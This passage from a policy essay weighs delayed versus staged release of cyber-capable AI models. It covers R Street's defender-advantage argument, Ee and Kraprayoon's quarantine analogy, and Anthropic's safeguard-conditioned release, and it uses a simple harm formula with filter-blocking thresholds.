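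R Street's better argument is about a bank and an attacker with the same model. The bank can scan its own source code, while the attacker has to probe the bank's systems from outside. Each fix is also permanent, so the attacker has to keep finding new flaws. Both points raise the defenders' gain relative to the attackers'. They apply best to programs that the bank wrote itself and scans promptly. Much of the bank's software contains open-source code that the attacker can read just as easily, and a bank that needs months to approve the model can't use it to scan anything in the first weeks.

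Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, accept a delay for the public but think that it achieves little by itself. They compare it to a quarantine, which gains time for making and distributing a vaccine. The time is limited, since they expect open-weight models to trail the leading ones by about eight months. They want governments to use it for three jobs:

- deciding which defenders need help first, such as water and power suppliers, or security companies that serve many customers at once
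- turning the model into tools that a hospital or utility can run safely, and testing them on simulated copies of its systems
- sending engineers to install those tools where the staff can't do it themselves.

ARPA-H, an American health research agency, already spends more than $40 million on a programme of this kind for hospitals. In the formula, such work cuts the months that ordinary firms lose and raises what they gain per month once they have the model. If ordinary firms finish all their approval work during the delay, their loss drops from 5 units to 1, and even withholding the model from everyone reduces harm by 3 units, but if nobody does the work, the delay adds 1 unit of harm. Ee and Kraprayoon favour early access for selected defenders, which would improve both results. They concede that restricting access slows useful innovation, makes a developer's claims about its model hard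 to check and divides organisations into those with the model and those without.

Their plan would be hard to carry out in a two-month delay. A government programme that takes a year to hire its engineers would at best help with the next model.

Anthropic has tied general release to better safeguards instead of a date. In May it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. It promised a general release once it had developed "the far stronger safeguards we need", and in the meantime gave the model to selected defenders. Anthropic assumes that attackers would gain a lot from an unprotected model, because almost anyone could use it to exploit flawed software at little expense. It also assumes that patching limits what most defenders outside that group would gain, and that many of them can make progress with public models.

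By November, Anthropic had released several strong models with filters but paused the general release of newer ones, because its classifiers weren't good enough for them. The classifiers had presumably improved, but stronger models need better filters. In the example, filters have to block 70% of the attackers' gain before a public release is worth adding to staged access. If a new model doubles what attackers could gain and adds nothing for ordinary firms, the filters have to block 85%.

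The condition may take a long time to meet, which weakens this position because Anthropic expects other companies to have similar models soon. Just Security notes that safeguards work as a strategy only if every comparable model has them, including Chinese open-source ones. Once an unfiltered model of the same strength is available, attackers lose almost nothing when Anthropic waits, but the delay still hurts firms that can't or won't use that model.
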